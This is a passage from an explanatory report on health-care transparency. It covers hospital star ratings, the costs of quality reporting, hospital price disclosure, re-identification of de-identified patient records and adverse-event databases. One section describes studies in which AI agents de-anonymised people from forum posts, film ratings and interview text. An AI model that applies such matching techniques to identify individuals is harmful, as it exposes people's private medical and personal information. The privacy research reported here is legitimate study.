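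The choice to score hospitals against the average rather than a fixed standard mattered more. Under CMS's method, a hospital whose patients typically spend 151 minutes in the emergency department scores zero because that time is average. Barclay and his colleagues scored times against a fixed standard instead, and the same hospital got 99 out of 100. When they used fixed standards for every measure, 55 percent of hospitals received a different star rating.

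They then varied the scoring, the grouping and the weights together in 10,000 simulations. On average, about half of the hospitals changed star ratings, and 39 percent of five-star hospitals fell below five stars. But 79 percent of hospitals with four or five stars kept at least four. Readers can therefore put some trust in the difference between five stars and two, but not much in the difference between five and four.

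In *Simulating the Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings With Random Measure Weights*, Pollock, Ubl and colleagues (2025) gave each of 45 measures a random weight, and repeated this 100,000 times. Nearly half of 2,700 hospitals reached the top tenth at least once, but once in 100,000 attempts is a very low bar, and many random weights are ones that no expert would choose. A more informative result is that 62 percent of five-star hospitals were in the top tenth in at least half of the simulations. No hospital was in the top tenth on even half of the individual measures, so any overall rating hides weaknesses that may matter to a particular patient.

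### Rating bodies that disagree

Private organisations also rate American hospitals. Badr, Nahle and colleagues (2024), in *Hospital Rating Organizations' Quality and Patient Safety Scores*, compared Medicare's stars with the A to F safety grades of the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit, for 2,384 hospitals. Treating an A as five stars, a B as four and so on, they found the two ratings differed for 70 percent of the hospitals.

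That figure exaggerates the disagreement, because Leapfrog gives far more top grades. Even if both had ranked the hospitals in the same order, about 57 percent of the hospitals would have received different ratings. But almost none would have received ratings two or more levels apart, whereas a quarter did. Leapfrog concentrates on safety, while Medicare's stars also cover matters such as readmissions and patients' opinions, so a hospital can deserve a different rating from each.

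Disagreement is harder to excuse when it concerns events that should be easy to count. Leapfrog recorded 198 hospitals where surgeons had left an object inside a patient, and the rating company Healthgrades recorded 444. Only 164 hospitals were on both lists. The two lists may have covered different periods and patients, but few people choosing a hospital would know that.

A hospital with several ratings can advertise the best one. Healthgrades, Leapfrog and the magazine publisher US News charge hospitals to use their ratings in marketing. Each rating body may also request a separate set of data, which adds to hospitals' reporting work.

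### What reporting costs

*The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting* (Saraswathula and colleagues, 2023) examined Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, which reported 162 quality measures to outside bodies in 2018. Staff spent about 108,000 hours preparing and reporting the data, equivalent to more than 50 people working full time. This cost about $5 million in staff time and $600,000 in fees to outside companies, not including any work to improve care. Johns Hopkins is a large teaching hospital, so its total would not apply to a small hospital, but a small hospital has fewer patients over whom to spread the cost.

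*Impact of the Mobile HealthPROMISE Platform on the Quality of Care* cites an earlier estimate by Chen and Bates that put each hospital's total spending on inpatient quality improvement at $2 million to $21 million, most of it for collecting and reporting data.

Doctors' practices also spend a lot of time on reporting. In *US Physician Practices Spend More Than $15.4 Billion Annually to Report Quality Measures*, Casalino and colleagues (2016) surveyed practices in four common specialties. The practices estimated that doctors and their staff spent 785 hours a year per doctor on quality measures, or about 15 hours a week. People who resent a task may overestimate how long it takes, but even half that time would be a heavy burden.

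The cost of reporting depends heavily on how staff get the data. For some measures, a nurse or clerk has to read a patient's record and enter the relevant facts in a form. At 20 minutes a record, 3,000 patients would take 1,000 hours. A random sample of 100 would take about 33 hours but give a less precise result. If the facts are already in standard fields of an electronic record, software can extract them for every patient at little extra cost once someone has set it up.

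The Johns Hopkins figures support this only in part. The average yearly staff cost was about $1,900 for each electronic measure and $34,000 for each measure that staff extracted by hand. But measures based on bills, which the hospital had to produce anyway, cost the most, at nearly $38,000 each. The hospital may have had to pay people to check that the diagnoses on the bills were complete, since an omission could make its results look worse. The study also included only four electronic measures, which may have been unusually simple.

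Hospitals can make collecting data by hand cheaper by using the same records for several measures. *How to limit the burden of data collection for Quality Indicators* describes a French project that tested this in 36 volunteer hospitals. The project took four measures, including pain management and communication with family doctors, from one small sample of records, hardly larger than a single measure would have needed. Measures for particular diseases cost more because a doctor had to read the records.

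Some expensive data are worth having. For example, the clinical details in New York's heart surgery registry allowed fairer comparisons than Medicare's billing data did. Cheap data can also cause problems if a misleading death rate leads patients to choose the wrong hospital or managers spend months disputing it. Bevan and Hamblin argue that spending on measurement instead of care is justified only if the measurement changes care, a standard that even an accurate and inexpensive measure fails if nobody acts on it.

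Very little is known about which measures pass this test. The studies of Johns Hopkins and of doctors' practices measured costs, but not how much each measure improved care. Studies of public reporting usually look at care and leave out costs, and they tend to evaluate a whole programme, so they cannot show which of its measures were worth collecting. The case is stronger for dropping measures on which nearly all hospitals already do well, and for getting rating bodies to agree on one definition when they ask for slightly different versions of the same figure. Sometimes better data already exist. For example, Medicare held the hospital bills that revealed thousands of serious falls missing from nursing homes' own reports.

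## Published hospital charges and prices

Medicare's star ratings cover a hospital's care but not its prices. American hospitals long treated the prices they negotiated with insurers as confidential, so patients and the employers who paid for much of their care could seldom compare prices in advance. Since 2013 the federal government has published hospitals' list charges and Medicare's payments to named doctors, and has required hospitals to publish their negotiated prices.

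### Charge, price and bill

A hospital's list charge is its price before any discount, and few people pay it. The negotiated price is what the hospital has agreed to accept from a particular insurer. The insurer and the patient split that amount according to the patient's policy. Many American policies have a deductible, a sum the patient must pay each year before the insurer contributes. After that, the patient may still owe a percentage of each bill.

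Suppose a hospital's list charge for a knee scan is $3,000. Two insured patients each have $500 left to pay on their deductibles, and then owe 20 percent of the rest. A third patient has no insurance.

| | Price of the scan | Patient pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient insured by Northern | $1,000 | $600 | $400 |
| Patient insured by Southern | $1,600 | $720 | $880 |
| Uninsured patient paying cash | $1,100 | $1,100 | – |

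Southern's price is 60 percent higher than Northern's, but its patient pays only 20 percent more. If she had already met her deductible, she would owe $320. The list charge still matters because some contracts set the negotiated price as a percentage of it.

Even the negotiated price may not cover the full cost of a visit, because doctors and laboratories often bill separately. *Concordance of Disclosed Hospital Prices With Total Reimbursements for Hospital-Based Care* (Horný, Shafer and Dusetzina, 2021) examined 4.5 million hospital visits for care that patients could plan ahead. Separate bills made up a substantial part of the total and were only weakly correlated with the hospital's own price. A patient who picked the cheapest hospital could therefore have a larger total bill.

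### Medicare's releases of 2013 and 2014

In May 2013 CMS published what more than 3,000 hospitals charged for the 100 most common types of Medicare hospital stay, alongside what Medicare paid. Average charges for a joint replacement ranged from $5,300 at a hospital in Oklahoma to $223,000 at one in California. The gap drew press coverage, but Medicare pays by its own formula, so the charges were a poor guide to what anyone had paid for the operations.

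Lower charges do not necessarily mean lower payments either. Christensen, Floyd and Maffett studied billing data for more than 2 million procedures in places with and without rules on publishing charges. According to Chicago Booth's *In Health Care, Transparency May Affect Prices, but Not Patients’ Bills*, charges fell where the rules applied, but the amounts patients and insurers paid did not change significantly. The hospital in the example could cut its charge from $3,000 to $2,500, give Southern a smaller discount and still collect $1,600.

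Medicare's payments to individual doctors stayed secret longer. In 1979 a federal court in Florida barred the government from disclosing them, to protect doctors' privacy. Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, challenged the ban, and a judge lifted it in 2013. In April 2014 CMS published data on $77 billion in 2012 payments to more than 880,000 doctors and other practitioners.

Reporters soon found that about 2 percent of the doctors had received roughly a quarter of the money. Investigators could start with those doctors, but a large total did not prove fraud, or even a high income, because the payments included the cost of drugs that doctors gave in their offices. An eye doctor who gave 1,000 injections of a $2,000 drug would appear to have received $2 million, although most of it would have gone to the drug's supplier.

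### The rule on negotiated prices

Since January 2021, hospitals have had to post a data file with the prices of everything they provide. As GAO's *Health Care Transparency* (2024) explains, the file must give the list charge, the cash price, the price negotiated with each health plan, and the lowest and highest negotiated prices. For the knee scan, the lowest and highest would be $1,000 and $1,600. Hospitals must also either display prices for at least 300 services that patients can schedule in advance or offer an online tool that estimates a patient's own bill.

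CMS has since tightened the requirements. Since July 2024, hospitals have had to use a standard template for the file and link to it from their home pages. When a contract set a price by a percentage or formula instead of a dollar amount, hospitals previously had to give an average of past payments. Under the 2026 rules, they must give the median, the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the number of payments, according to CMS's *Hospital Price Transparency* (2026). A reader can see whether a median payment of $8,000 comes from 200 similar bills or from three very different ones.

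CMS told hospitals in a briefing on the changes that a named person must now attest to each file. A hospital fined for breaking the rules can have the fine cut by 35 percent if it gives up its right to a hearing. CMS does not offer this reduction to hospitals that fail to publish a file, or that display no prices for services patients can schedule (CMS, 2025).

### Files that were missing or hard to use

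Many hospitals did not comply at first. Between January and March 2023, the inspector general's auditors checked the websites of 100 hospitals, 30 of them from the three largest hospital systems, according to Advisory Board (2024). HHS OIG's *Not All Selected Hospitals Complied With the Hospital Price Transparency Rule* reports that 37 of the 100 failed. Of these, 34 failed on the data file and 14 on the display for patients, with some failing on both. The auditors estimated that 46 percent of the 5,879 hospitals covered by the rule were breaking it. That is higher than the share in the sample because the three large systems did better than the rest and made up only about 6 percent of all hospitals.

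CMS officials estimated that full compliance rose from 27 percent in February 2021 to 70 percent in November 2022. The inspector general's figure implies 54 percent a few months later. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, so CMS and the inspector general probably differed in how strictly they applied the rule.

Hospitals also posted files that were difficult or impossible to use. GAO interviewed 16 organisations that used the data or represented people who did, including insurers, employers and researchers. They described password-protected files and files with so many repeated entries that downloads failed. Some hospitals put in columns what others put in rows. Some left out the billing codes that identify a service, or did not make clear which health plan a price belonged to. A blank cell could mean that the hospital did not offer a service, had no fixed price for it, or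 had not disclosed the price. Some prices were plainly wrong, such as knee replacements at more than $1 million.

The standard template should fix the differences in layout, but hospitals still price the same care in different units. If one hospital charges $2,000 a day and another charges $7,000 for the whole stay, the first costs less for a three-day stay but more for a four-day one. Companies that sell cleaned-up versions of the data may use average lengths of stay to make such prices comparable. CMS cannot make hospitals price in the same way.

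### What enforcement changed

In 2022 CMS raised the maximum annual fine from about $110,000 to more than $2 million, with larger fines for larger hospitals. Kong and Ji (2023), in *Provision of Hospital Price Information After Increases in Financial Penalties*, tracked 4,377 hospitals and found that compliance rose from 70.4 percent in 2021 to 87.7 percent in 2022, with larger increases where the potential penalty was larger. Their percentages are well above the official ones, which suggests they used an easier test of compliance, but such a test can still detect a rise. Large hospitals may also have had more staff to prepare the files, so the larger fines may not fully explain their larger increases.

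CMS rarely had to impose the fines. GAO found that from 2021 to 2023 CMS reviewed 1,746 hospitals, took action against 1,287 and fined 14, for a total of just over $4 million. These figures do not measure how common violations were, because CMS mostly reviewed hospitals that people had complained about. About a third of the cases that CMS had closed by May 2024 involved hospitals with no file, and 35 percent involved missing negotiated prices. Cases that began in 2021 took an average of 357 days to close, and those that began in 2023 took 153. These averages overstate the improvement, because the slowest cases from 2023 were still open and were left out.

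Enforcement did more to make hospitals post files than to make the files accurate. CMS checked whether a file had the required types of price, but did not routinely check whether the prices were accurate or covered every service and insurer. By the time of GAO's report, CMS had not fined any hospital for incomplete or inaccurate figures. GAO suggested that CMS check a random sample, or compare hospitals' files with the prices insurers have had to publish since 2022. CMS has since asked the public how to ensure that the files are accurate and complete.

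The government sent many more warnings in 2026. *Trump administration warns more than 500 hospitals to provide more price information* (Boak, 2026) reported that more than 500 hospitals had received warnings or requests for a plan to comply since April. But CMS fined only one hospital in the first half of the year, according to *Hospital price transparency in 2026* (Becker's Hospital Review). In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warned two dozen hospital systems that incomplete or misleading prices could break that law (Hughes, 2026, *FTC escalates price transparency crackdown with warning letters to hospitals*).

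### Lower prices in New Hampshire

New Hampshire's HealthCost website, launched in March 2007, was more helpful to patients. Patients entered their insurer and remaining deductible, and the site listed providers by what the patient would have to pay. The state calculated the prices from insurers' records of actual payments, so it did not depend on hospitals to report them.

In *Equilibrium Effects of Health Care Price Information*, Brown studied more than 9 million claims for X-rays and other scans from 2005 to 2011. The website covered 70 of the scans' billing codes and left out 219. Over five years, the total cost of the listed scans fell by 3 percent relative to the others, and the patients' share fell by 5 percent.

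Only about 8 percent of the patients who could have used New Hampshire's website for a scan did so. Some of them switched to cheaper providers, but prices also fell by about 2 percent for patients who stayed with the same provider and insurer, so patients who had never heard of the website also benefited. The price drop took more than two years to appear, which makes sense because providers and insurers renegotiate at most once a year. The website might also have affected the prices of unlisted scans, which would distort the comparison between listed and unlisted scans, but Brown found similar results when he compared New Hampshire with other states.

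### Danish concrete

Publishing prices can also raise them, because sellers see what their competitors charge. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete. Firms had public price lists but gave customers secret discounts averaging 25 to 31 percent. The authority hoped builders would use the figures to find better deals.

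In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997), Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard examined the resulting data on two grades of concrete from 18 production sites. Average prices rose 15 to 20 percent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 percent. Around Aarhus, four plants that held nearly the whole local market raised their prices 20 to 25 percent between April and July 1994, just after the first figures came out. Their prices had differed from the average by up to 30 percent, but the gap narrowed to 2 to 4 percent as the largest discounts disappeared.

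Publishing prices can discourage discounts because rivals can see and match them. In a simple example, two firms each sell 100 loads a month at a price of 100, and each load costs 70 to supply, so each firm earns 3,000. If one secretly cuts its price to 90 and takes 60 loads from its rival, it earns 160 × 20 = 3,200. If the rival sees the cut and matches it, both go back to selling 100 loads and earn only 2,000 each. When prices are public, each firm can foresee this and stop discounting without any agreement between them. Economists call this tacit collusion.

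Albaek and his co-authors considered other explanations. Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level, and the plants had plenty of spare capacity. Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement became cheaper. However, they had no prices from before January 1994, or from regions where the authority published nothing, so they could not rule out every other cause. The authority stopped publishing in 1996, after noticing that actual prices were moving closer to list prices only because actual prices were rising.

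### Whether hospitals do the same

The best test in health care so far is a randomised trial of publishing doctors' list charges in New York State, reported in *The Impact of Price Transparency in Outpatient Provider Markets* (Barnes, Glied and colleagues, 2024). The researchers worked with a nonprofit price website. They divided the trial into 1,767 combinations of procedure and area (57 procedures in 31 areas) and randomly chose 948 in which the site would show each provider's own charge. In the rest, the site showed only typical local charges. The data covered more than 110 million insurance claims.

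Charges rose by 0.75 percent where the site named providers, mostly among those that had been cheap. Patients did not shift towards cheaper providers. The researchers consider these results consistent with tacit collusion among providers who learned they were charging less than their peers. But the increase was much smaller than the Danish one, and it was in list charges, which only loosely track what insurers pay.

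Studies of the federal rule have found prices moving closer together. *Transparency, Repricing, and Price Convergence in Cancer Care* (2026) followed negotiated prices for 89 cancer services at 228 hospitals from December 2021 to June 2024. When disclosure of a service's price was 10 percentage points higher, its annual price change after inflation was 0.82 points lower. Turquoise Health, a price-data company that contributed to the study, says that prices rose at hospitals that had been cheap. The company's own analysis of 37 common services, *Is price transparency helping?*, found that high prices fell 6.3 percent a year and low ones rose 3.4 percent.

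Neither analysis had prices from before the rule, so the convergence might have started earlier. Some of it may also be a statistical effect, because a price that is unusually low in the first file, perhaps by mistake, will tend to look more normal in later files. Experts told Axios that the rules had not yet lowered patients' costs across the board (*Transparency rules may even out hospital prices*, 2024).

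Hospital prices have therefore not jumped the way Danish concrete prices did, though low-priced hospitals may be catching up with their neighbours. They could do so without colluding, because a hospital that learns that an insurer pays more across town can ask for the same. Large insurers can also use the published figures to demand lower prices, whereas Danish builders had only a few local plants to choose from and probably much less bargaining power.

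### Who gained from the data

Few insured patients use the published prices. *The hospital price transparency rule is working, but patients still need help* (Yaraghi and Pan, 2025) compared Florida hospitals that obeyed the federal rule with hospitals that did not. Patients who were paying for planned care themselves became more likely to choose the hospitals that published prices, but insured patients did not. The hospitals that complied may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with patients' incentives, since an insured patient often pays the same at any hospital.

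Insurers and hospital groups have been the main users of published hospital prices, mostly in negotiations with each other, according to NPR's *Hospitals are posting prices for patients. It's mostly industry using the data* (2026). The clearest documented gain was in New Hampshire. KFF Health News' *How Much Does That X-Ray Cost?* reported that in 2010 Anthem, the state's largest insurer, won $10 million in concessions from Exeter Hospital after using the HealthCost website to argue that the hospital was too expensive.

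Employers can use the data to check on the companies that run their health plans. GAO describes a lawsuit in which an employer compared a hospital's published prices with its own plan's claims and alleged that the plan's administrator had failed to pass on discounts negotiated with the hospital.

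## De-identified patient records that could be traced to people

New York's report cards named surgeons, but not the patients whose records were used to produce the figures. Some governments have released the records themselves, with one line for each hospital stay or bill, so that outsiders can do their own analysis. Researchers have used American states' hospital records, for example, to compare motorcycle accidents in states with and without helmet laws (Latanya Sweeney, *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, 2015). Officials usually de-identify the records first by removing names, addresses and other direct identifiers. Re-identification means working out whom a de-identified record describes, usually by matching it with other information.

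### How ordinary facts single people out

Suppose a hospital publishes these six invented records:

| Age | Sex | Postcode | Admitted | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | F | 40211 | 3 March | Broken wrist |
| 36 | F | 40215 | 9 March | Depression |
| 38 | F | 40218 | 21 March | Asthma |
| 61 | M | 40211 | 3 March | Heart attack |
| 64 | M | 40215 | 9 March | Alcohol dependence |
| 67 | M | 40218 | 21 March | Pneumonia |

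A neighbour who saw an ambulance collect a 64-year-old man on 9 March can find his de-identified record and learn that he is dependent on alcohol. Only one record matches his age, his postcode and the date, even though none of these is unusual on its own.

A common safeguard, k-anonymity, requires each combination of facts an outsider might know to match at least k people in the data. If the hospital gave ages by decade, cut postcodes to their first three digits and gave only the month of admission, the three women's records would differ only in diagnosis, and so would the three men's. The table would then meet the requirement for k = 3, and the neighbour could not tell which record belonged to which man. Medicare's agency similarly withholds any count of fewer than 11 patients from tables, according to *PrivMeSA* (2026), a study of privacy in medical AI.

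The safeguard can still fail. If all three men were dependent on alcohol, the neighbour would learn the patient's diagnosis without knowing which record was his. Officials also have to guess what outsiders know. The coarser table is less useful too, because nobody could use it to check whether patients admitted at weekends are more likely to die.

In 1997 Sweeney calculated that date of birth and sex give 365 × 2 × 78 = 56,940 combinations over a typical lifespan, while an average American postcode has about 25,000 residents. Many people must therefore be the only person in their postcode with their birth date and sex. To test this, she bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20 and used it to find the governor's record in a de-identified file on state employees. Her experiment influenced the federal privacy rules for hospitals and insurers, but those rules do not apply to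 states that collect and release records themselves. Of the 33 states that later sold or shared such data, only three met the federal standard.

### Washington State's hospital records

Anyone could pay Washington State $50 for its records of all 648,384 hospital stays in 2011. Sweeney tried to match these records to 81 people whose hospital visits had been reported in newspapers that year, mostly after road accidents. Exactly one record matched for 35 people (43 percent), more than one matched for 21, and none matched for 25.

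A Bloomberg reporter reached eight of the 35 people, and all eight confirmed that the record was theirs. This is good evidence that most of the matches were right, but not that all were. If three of the 35 matches had been wrong, a random check of eight would still have had a 45 percent chance of finding no mistake. Ten of the 35 records included potentially sensitive details, such as venereal disease or drug dependency.

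The 43 percent figure does not measure the risk to an average patient, because newspapers do not report most hospital stays. But an employer or relative may know as much about a patient's stay as a newspaper would print.

After Bloomberg published the results in 2013, Washington suspended sales and drew up a confidentiality agreement for buyers, according to Health Data Management's *States Review Rules After Patients Identified Via Health Records*. The state then introduced three levels of access. Anyone can download summary tables, and anyone who pays $50 and signs an agreement can get records with some details removed. Only applicants who pass a review can get everything the state used to sell.

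### Australia's billing records

In August 2016, Australia's health department published online the medical and prescription billing records of a tenth of the population, some going back to 1984. It had encrypted patients' and doctors' identity numbers, given years of birth instead of dates, merged the states into four regions, removed rare treatments and shifted the dates in each patient's records by up to two weeks. People downloaded the data about 1,500 times in a month, according to the privacy commissioner's report, *Publication of MBS/PBS data* (OAIC, 2018).

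Three computer scientists at the University of Melbourne, Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague, read the department's description of its method and suspected the encryption was weak. They reversed it for the doctors' numbers and told the government on 8 September. The department withdrew the data the same day but could not recall copies already made.

The researchers then showed that they could trace patients without breaking any encryption. *Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017) describes 43 searches based on public information about people such as politicians and footballers. Seven searches produced a single matching record. Some of these records could have belonged to strangers with similar histories, but the researchers thought that three or four were probably right. The data covered a one-tenth sample of the population, so only about four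 of the 43 people should have been in it. The researchers expected that they would have confidently identified 30 or 40 if they had had records for the whole population.

In March 2018 the commissioner found that the department had broken privacy law by disclosing information about doctors and by failing to assess the risks properly before publication. But he concluded that patients were not "reasonably identifiable", because identifying one took unusual facts or detailed knowledge of the person's medical history, and a match was hard to confirm. He still accepted that the researchers had probably identified a few people. The Melbourne team objected in *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) that they had already identified several patients with confidence.

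The two sides were judging different risks. A typical patient would have been hard to identify because their medical history is not public, but a footballer whose operations had been in the news might not have been. A test based on the typical patient does little to protect the people who are easiest to trace.

The government also proposed making it a crime to re-identify people in its published data, but the proposal did not become law. Culnane and his colleagues argued that such a law would discourage researchers from reporting flaws but would not stop an insurer from secretly matching the records with its own files. The department instead restricted the data to approved research organisations.

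### Tables, noise and supervised access

Publishing individual records in full allows the most scrutiny, because outsiders can investigate questions that the government did not think of or would rather avoid. Less detailed records can make those questions impossible to answer. For example, the researchers who found serious falls missing from nursing homes' reports needed exact dates, not just the month.

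Shifting dates also protects people less than one might expect. In the Australian data, more than 55,000 mothers had a unique combination of their own birth year and childbirth dates, even allowing for the two-week shifts. Culnane and colleagues calculated that shifts of up to 28 days would still leave 30,000 mothers unique. Shifts of up to 90 days, which would ruin many studies of pregnancy, would leave more than 9,000.

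Aggregated tables, such as the number of deaths at each hospital, protect patients better than individual records do. But they limit the comparisons readers can make, and readers cannot test whether a different risk adjustment would change a hospital's result. Small counts can also reveal who a patient is. In a separate Australian table that counted treatments by state, month and ten-year age band, 27 percent of the entries were unique.

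Officials can protect small counts by adding statistical noise, a random amount that makes each figure slightly wrong. In the method called differential privacy, they add enough noise to guarantee that, for any possible published result:

chance of that result with a patient's record included ≤ e^ε × chance of the same result without it

The smaller the privacy parameter ε is, the less anyone can learn about whether a particular patient is in the data. Adding a standard form of random noise with an average size of 3 to a single count gives an ε of one-third, so including or leaving out one patient can make any result at most about 40 percent more likely. The protection weakens as officials publish more figures about the same patients.

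Noise of that size hardly matters for a large hospital. If 400 of its 4,000 patients died, an error of 3 deaths would change the published death rate from 10 percent to 9.9 or 10.1 percent. At a small hospital where 4 of 40 patients died, the same error would change the rate from 10 percent to 2.5 or 17.5 percent. Noise therefore makes it hardest to scrutinise small hospitals and rare kinds of harm.

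Supervised access keeps the records detailed but limits who can see them. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, compare the British system to a reference library. Approved researchers analyse the records on the data holder's computers, cannot bring in other data without permission, and can take out only results that staff have checked. Ford and her colleagues estimate that the risk of re-identification from doctors' notes under these conditions is close to zero. But their calculation covers only names and other identifiers that the software failed to remove. It leaves out people who are recognisable from a combination of events, and it assumes that an attacker has almost no chance of getting in.

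A case at UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on half a million volunteers, shows how that assumption can fail. In April 2026 UK Biobank discovered three offers of its de-identified data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. It learned of the first only from an anonymous email. According to its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), the research institutions in two of the cases said that someone outside the approved project had used a registered researcher's account to export the data. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

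UK Biobank had no system for checking what researchers took out, so this was not a failure of the full British model. It closed its research platform until it could introduce such checks. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in November that the platform would reopen in phases, with stricter vetting and more active monitoring. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from this case that data holders must keep overseeing researchers after approving them.

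Supervised access also limits public accountability, because a journalist or a patients' group may not qualify and an agency that controls access could turn away its critics.

### How rare the harm is

Ford and her co-authors cite a review that found only six published attempts to re-identify people in health data, mostly by researchers trying to show it could be done. Only one attempt used data that met an existing de-identification standard, and that attempt identified about one person in 7,700. Another study found no re-identification or resulting harm among more than 90 million American health records leaked or hacked between 2019 and 2021.

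These figures suggest that mass re-identification is uncommon, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Most of the 90 million records came from internal systems or emails rather than de-identified research databases, so many probably still had names on them. Sweeney objects that the one-in-7,700 study only repeated her 1997 method on data that officials had since protected against it. Published attempts are also an incomplete record, since a court barred Sweeney from publishing how she re-identified children with cancer in Illinois data.

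Someone who loses a job offer because an employer identified their medical record in a state database is unlikely to find out why. In a 1996 survey that Sweeney cites, a third of 84 large companies said they used employees' medical records in decisions about hiring, promotion or dismissal. The survey does not show that any of these companies had re-identified public data, but it suggests they had a motive to do so.

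A Guardian investigation found that researchers had accidentally posted UK Biobank volunteers' data online. With one volunteer's consent, a reporter found that person's hospital diagnoses using only their month and year of birth and the details of a major operation, according to The Next Web. UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, responded in March 2026 by telling volunteers that in 14 years there had been no evidence of anyone being identified against their will. His statement is compatible with the reporter's test, because a record can be easy to trace even if nobody hostile has tried to trace it.

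People can also withdraw their data out of distrust, even if nobody has identified them. Rocher and Morley report in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that about 1.5 million people in England opted out of wider uses of their records during a dispute over a planned national database, which the government scrapped in 2016. The reaction to the Xianyu listings was much milder. A month after UK Biobank began contacting its volunteers, 158 had confirmed their withdrawal.

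### Matching with AI models

In Sweeney's study, a temporary worker with no technical training took up to two working days to find the records of five people whom the computer program had missed. AI agents, language models that can search the web and run programs, can now do similar work cheaply. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues gave agents descriptions of 338 Hacker News forum users, based on the users' posts but without names. The agents correctly identified 226 (67 percent), and about one in ten of the names they gave was wrong. Each search cost between $1 and $4. All of these users had openly linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

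Film ratings are closer in form to hospital records. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the de-identified ratings of 1,000 Netflix users, along with a few slightly inaccurate ratings by one of those users. With two ratings, an agent using GPT-5 identified the right user 79 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for an agent using Claude 4.5 and 56 to 60 percent for an older method that experts had designed for the task. With eight ratings, all of them were right at least 97 percent of the time.

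The main change is therefore that the matching no longer requires a specialist, as the older method did, because the agents needed only instructions in plain English. But a national health database has millions of patients rather than 1,000, which makes coincidental matches more likely.

Removing more details from text does not reliably stop the newest models from identifying people. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public profiles, and the best models identified the person in about 48 percent of them. The researchers then masked names of places, organisations and the like in a sample of the interviews that models could identify. At least one model still identified the person in 85 percent of the sample, though an attacker using only one model would identify fewer.

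None of these experiments used patient records, and AI can also help protect such records. Maier (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, reports that combining many AI detectors has made it very safe to replace the names in clinical notes. Replacing names does not remove the combinations of ordinary facts that identified people in Washington and Australia. Supervised access can keep an agent from comparing records with the open web, but it does not protect data that is already public. Anyone who kept one of the 1,500 downloads of the Australian data can still use a better model to try to identify patients in it.

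## Open and confidential reports of harm from medical care

Unlike patient records, which hospitals keep whether or not anyone plans to publish them, a report of harm exists only if somebody decides to write it, and a nurse who fears blame for a mistake may not. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an expert body that advised the US government, recommended two kinds of reporting. Hospitals would have to report deaths and serious injuries, and the public could see the results. Staff would report less serious errors voluntarily and in confidence.

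Federal agencies now publish individual reports about products such as vaccines, drugs and implants, while hospitals mostly report their staff's mistakes confidentially.

### What the open databases contain

The best-known open database is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which dates from 1990, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) run it. The FDA also set up FAERS for reports about drugs and MAUDE for those about medical devices. Manufacturers must report serious problems, but doctors, patients and relatives can file reports too.

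People can report an illness to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) without showing that a vaccine caused it. VAERS accepts every report without judging the cause, as HHS's *Guide to Interpreting VAERS Data* explains, and some reports describe car accidents. One doctor tested the system by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. According to HHS's *What is VAERS and what does it do*, the report would still be there if he had not removed it himself.

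These rules are loose because the first doctor to see an unknown side effect cannot know that the vaccine caused it. A system that required proof would exclude the reports that officials most need.

The databases also miss many events. Millions of injections leave people with sore arms, but hardly anyone reports them. HHS considers serious and unexpected events more likely to reach VAERS, especially if they happen soon after vaccination. Device makers have 30 days to report an event after learning of it, but they often report late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes an analysis that found more than 1.2 million late reports, over 400,000 of which arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event.

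A count of reports also doesn't show how often a device is used. Over 20 years, one FDA programme received 2.4 million reports about blood glucose meters, more than about any other device in the programme. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* includes the FDA's reply that about 10 percent of Americans have diabetes and most of them use a meter several times a day. If 20 million people tested their blood three times a day, they would do about 22 billion tests a year. The 120,000 reports in an average year would then be about one for every 180,000 tests. A heart pump with 500 reports could be far more dangerous if surgeons had used only 5,000 of the pumps.

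Analysts can partly get round the missing denominator by comparing reports with other reports:

proportional reporting ratio = share of one drug's reports that mention a reaction ÷ share of all other drugs' reports that mention it

Suppose 10 percent of the reports about a new drug mention liver failure (20 of 200), compared with 1 percent of the reports about other drugs (1,000 of 100,000). The ratio of 10 is a good reason to investigate, but it does not mean that patients on the drug are ten times as likely to have liver failure. A newspaper story linking the drug to liver failure could raise the ratio by prompting more people to report it.

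### Deaths that follow vaccination by coincidence

About nine in every 1,000 Americans die in an ordinary year. If doctors injected 100 million people of all ages with salt water, about 900,000 of them would die within a year, or roughly 2,500 a day. The death rate is much higher among very frail people. The second row of this table assumes that a quarter of nursing home residents die each year.

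| Group | Deaths expected within a day of injection | Deaths expected within a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people of all ages | 2,500 | 17,000 |
| 1 million nursing home residents | 700 | 4,800 |

In May 2021 the Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson told viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after Covid-19 vaccination in the United States since late December, or about 30 a day, and suggested that the real number was higher. The figure came from VAERS. By late April about 140 million Americans had received at least one dose, and about 3,400 people in a group that size would normally die each day. The rules for Covid-19 vaccines also required doctors to report any death after vaccination, whatever the cause, so the count was bound to exceed those for earlier vaccines.

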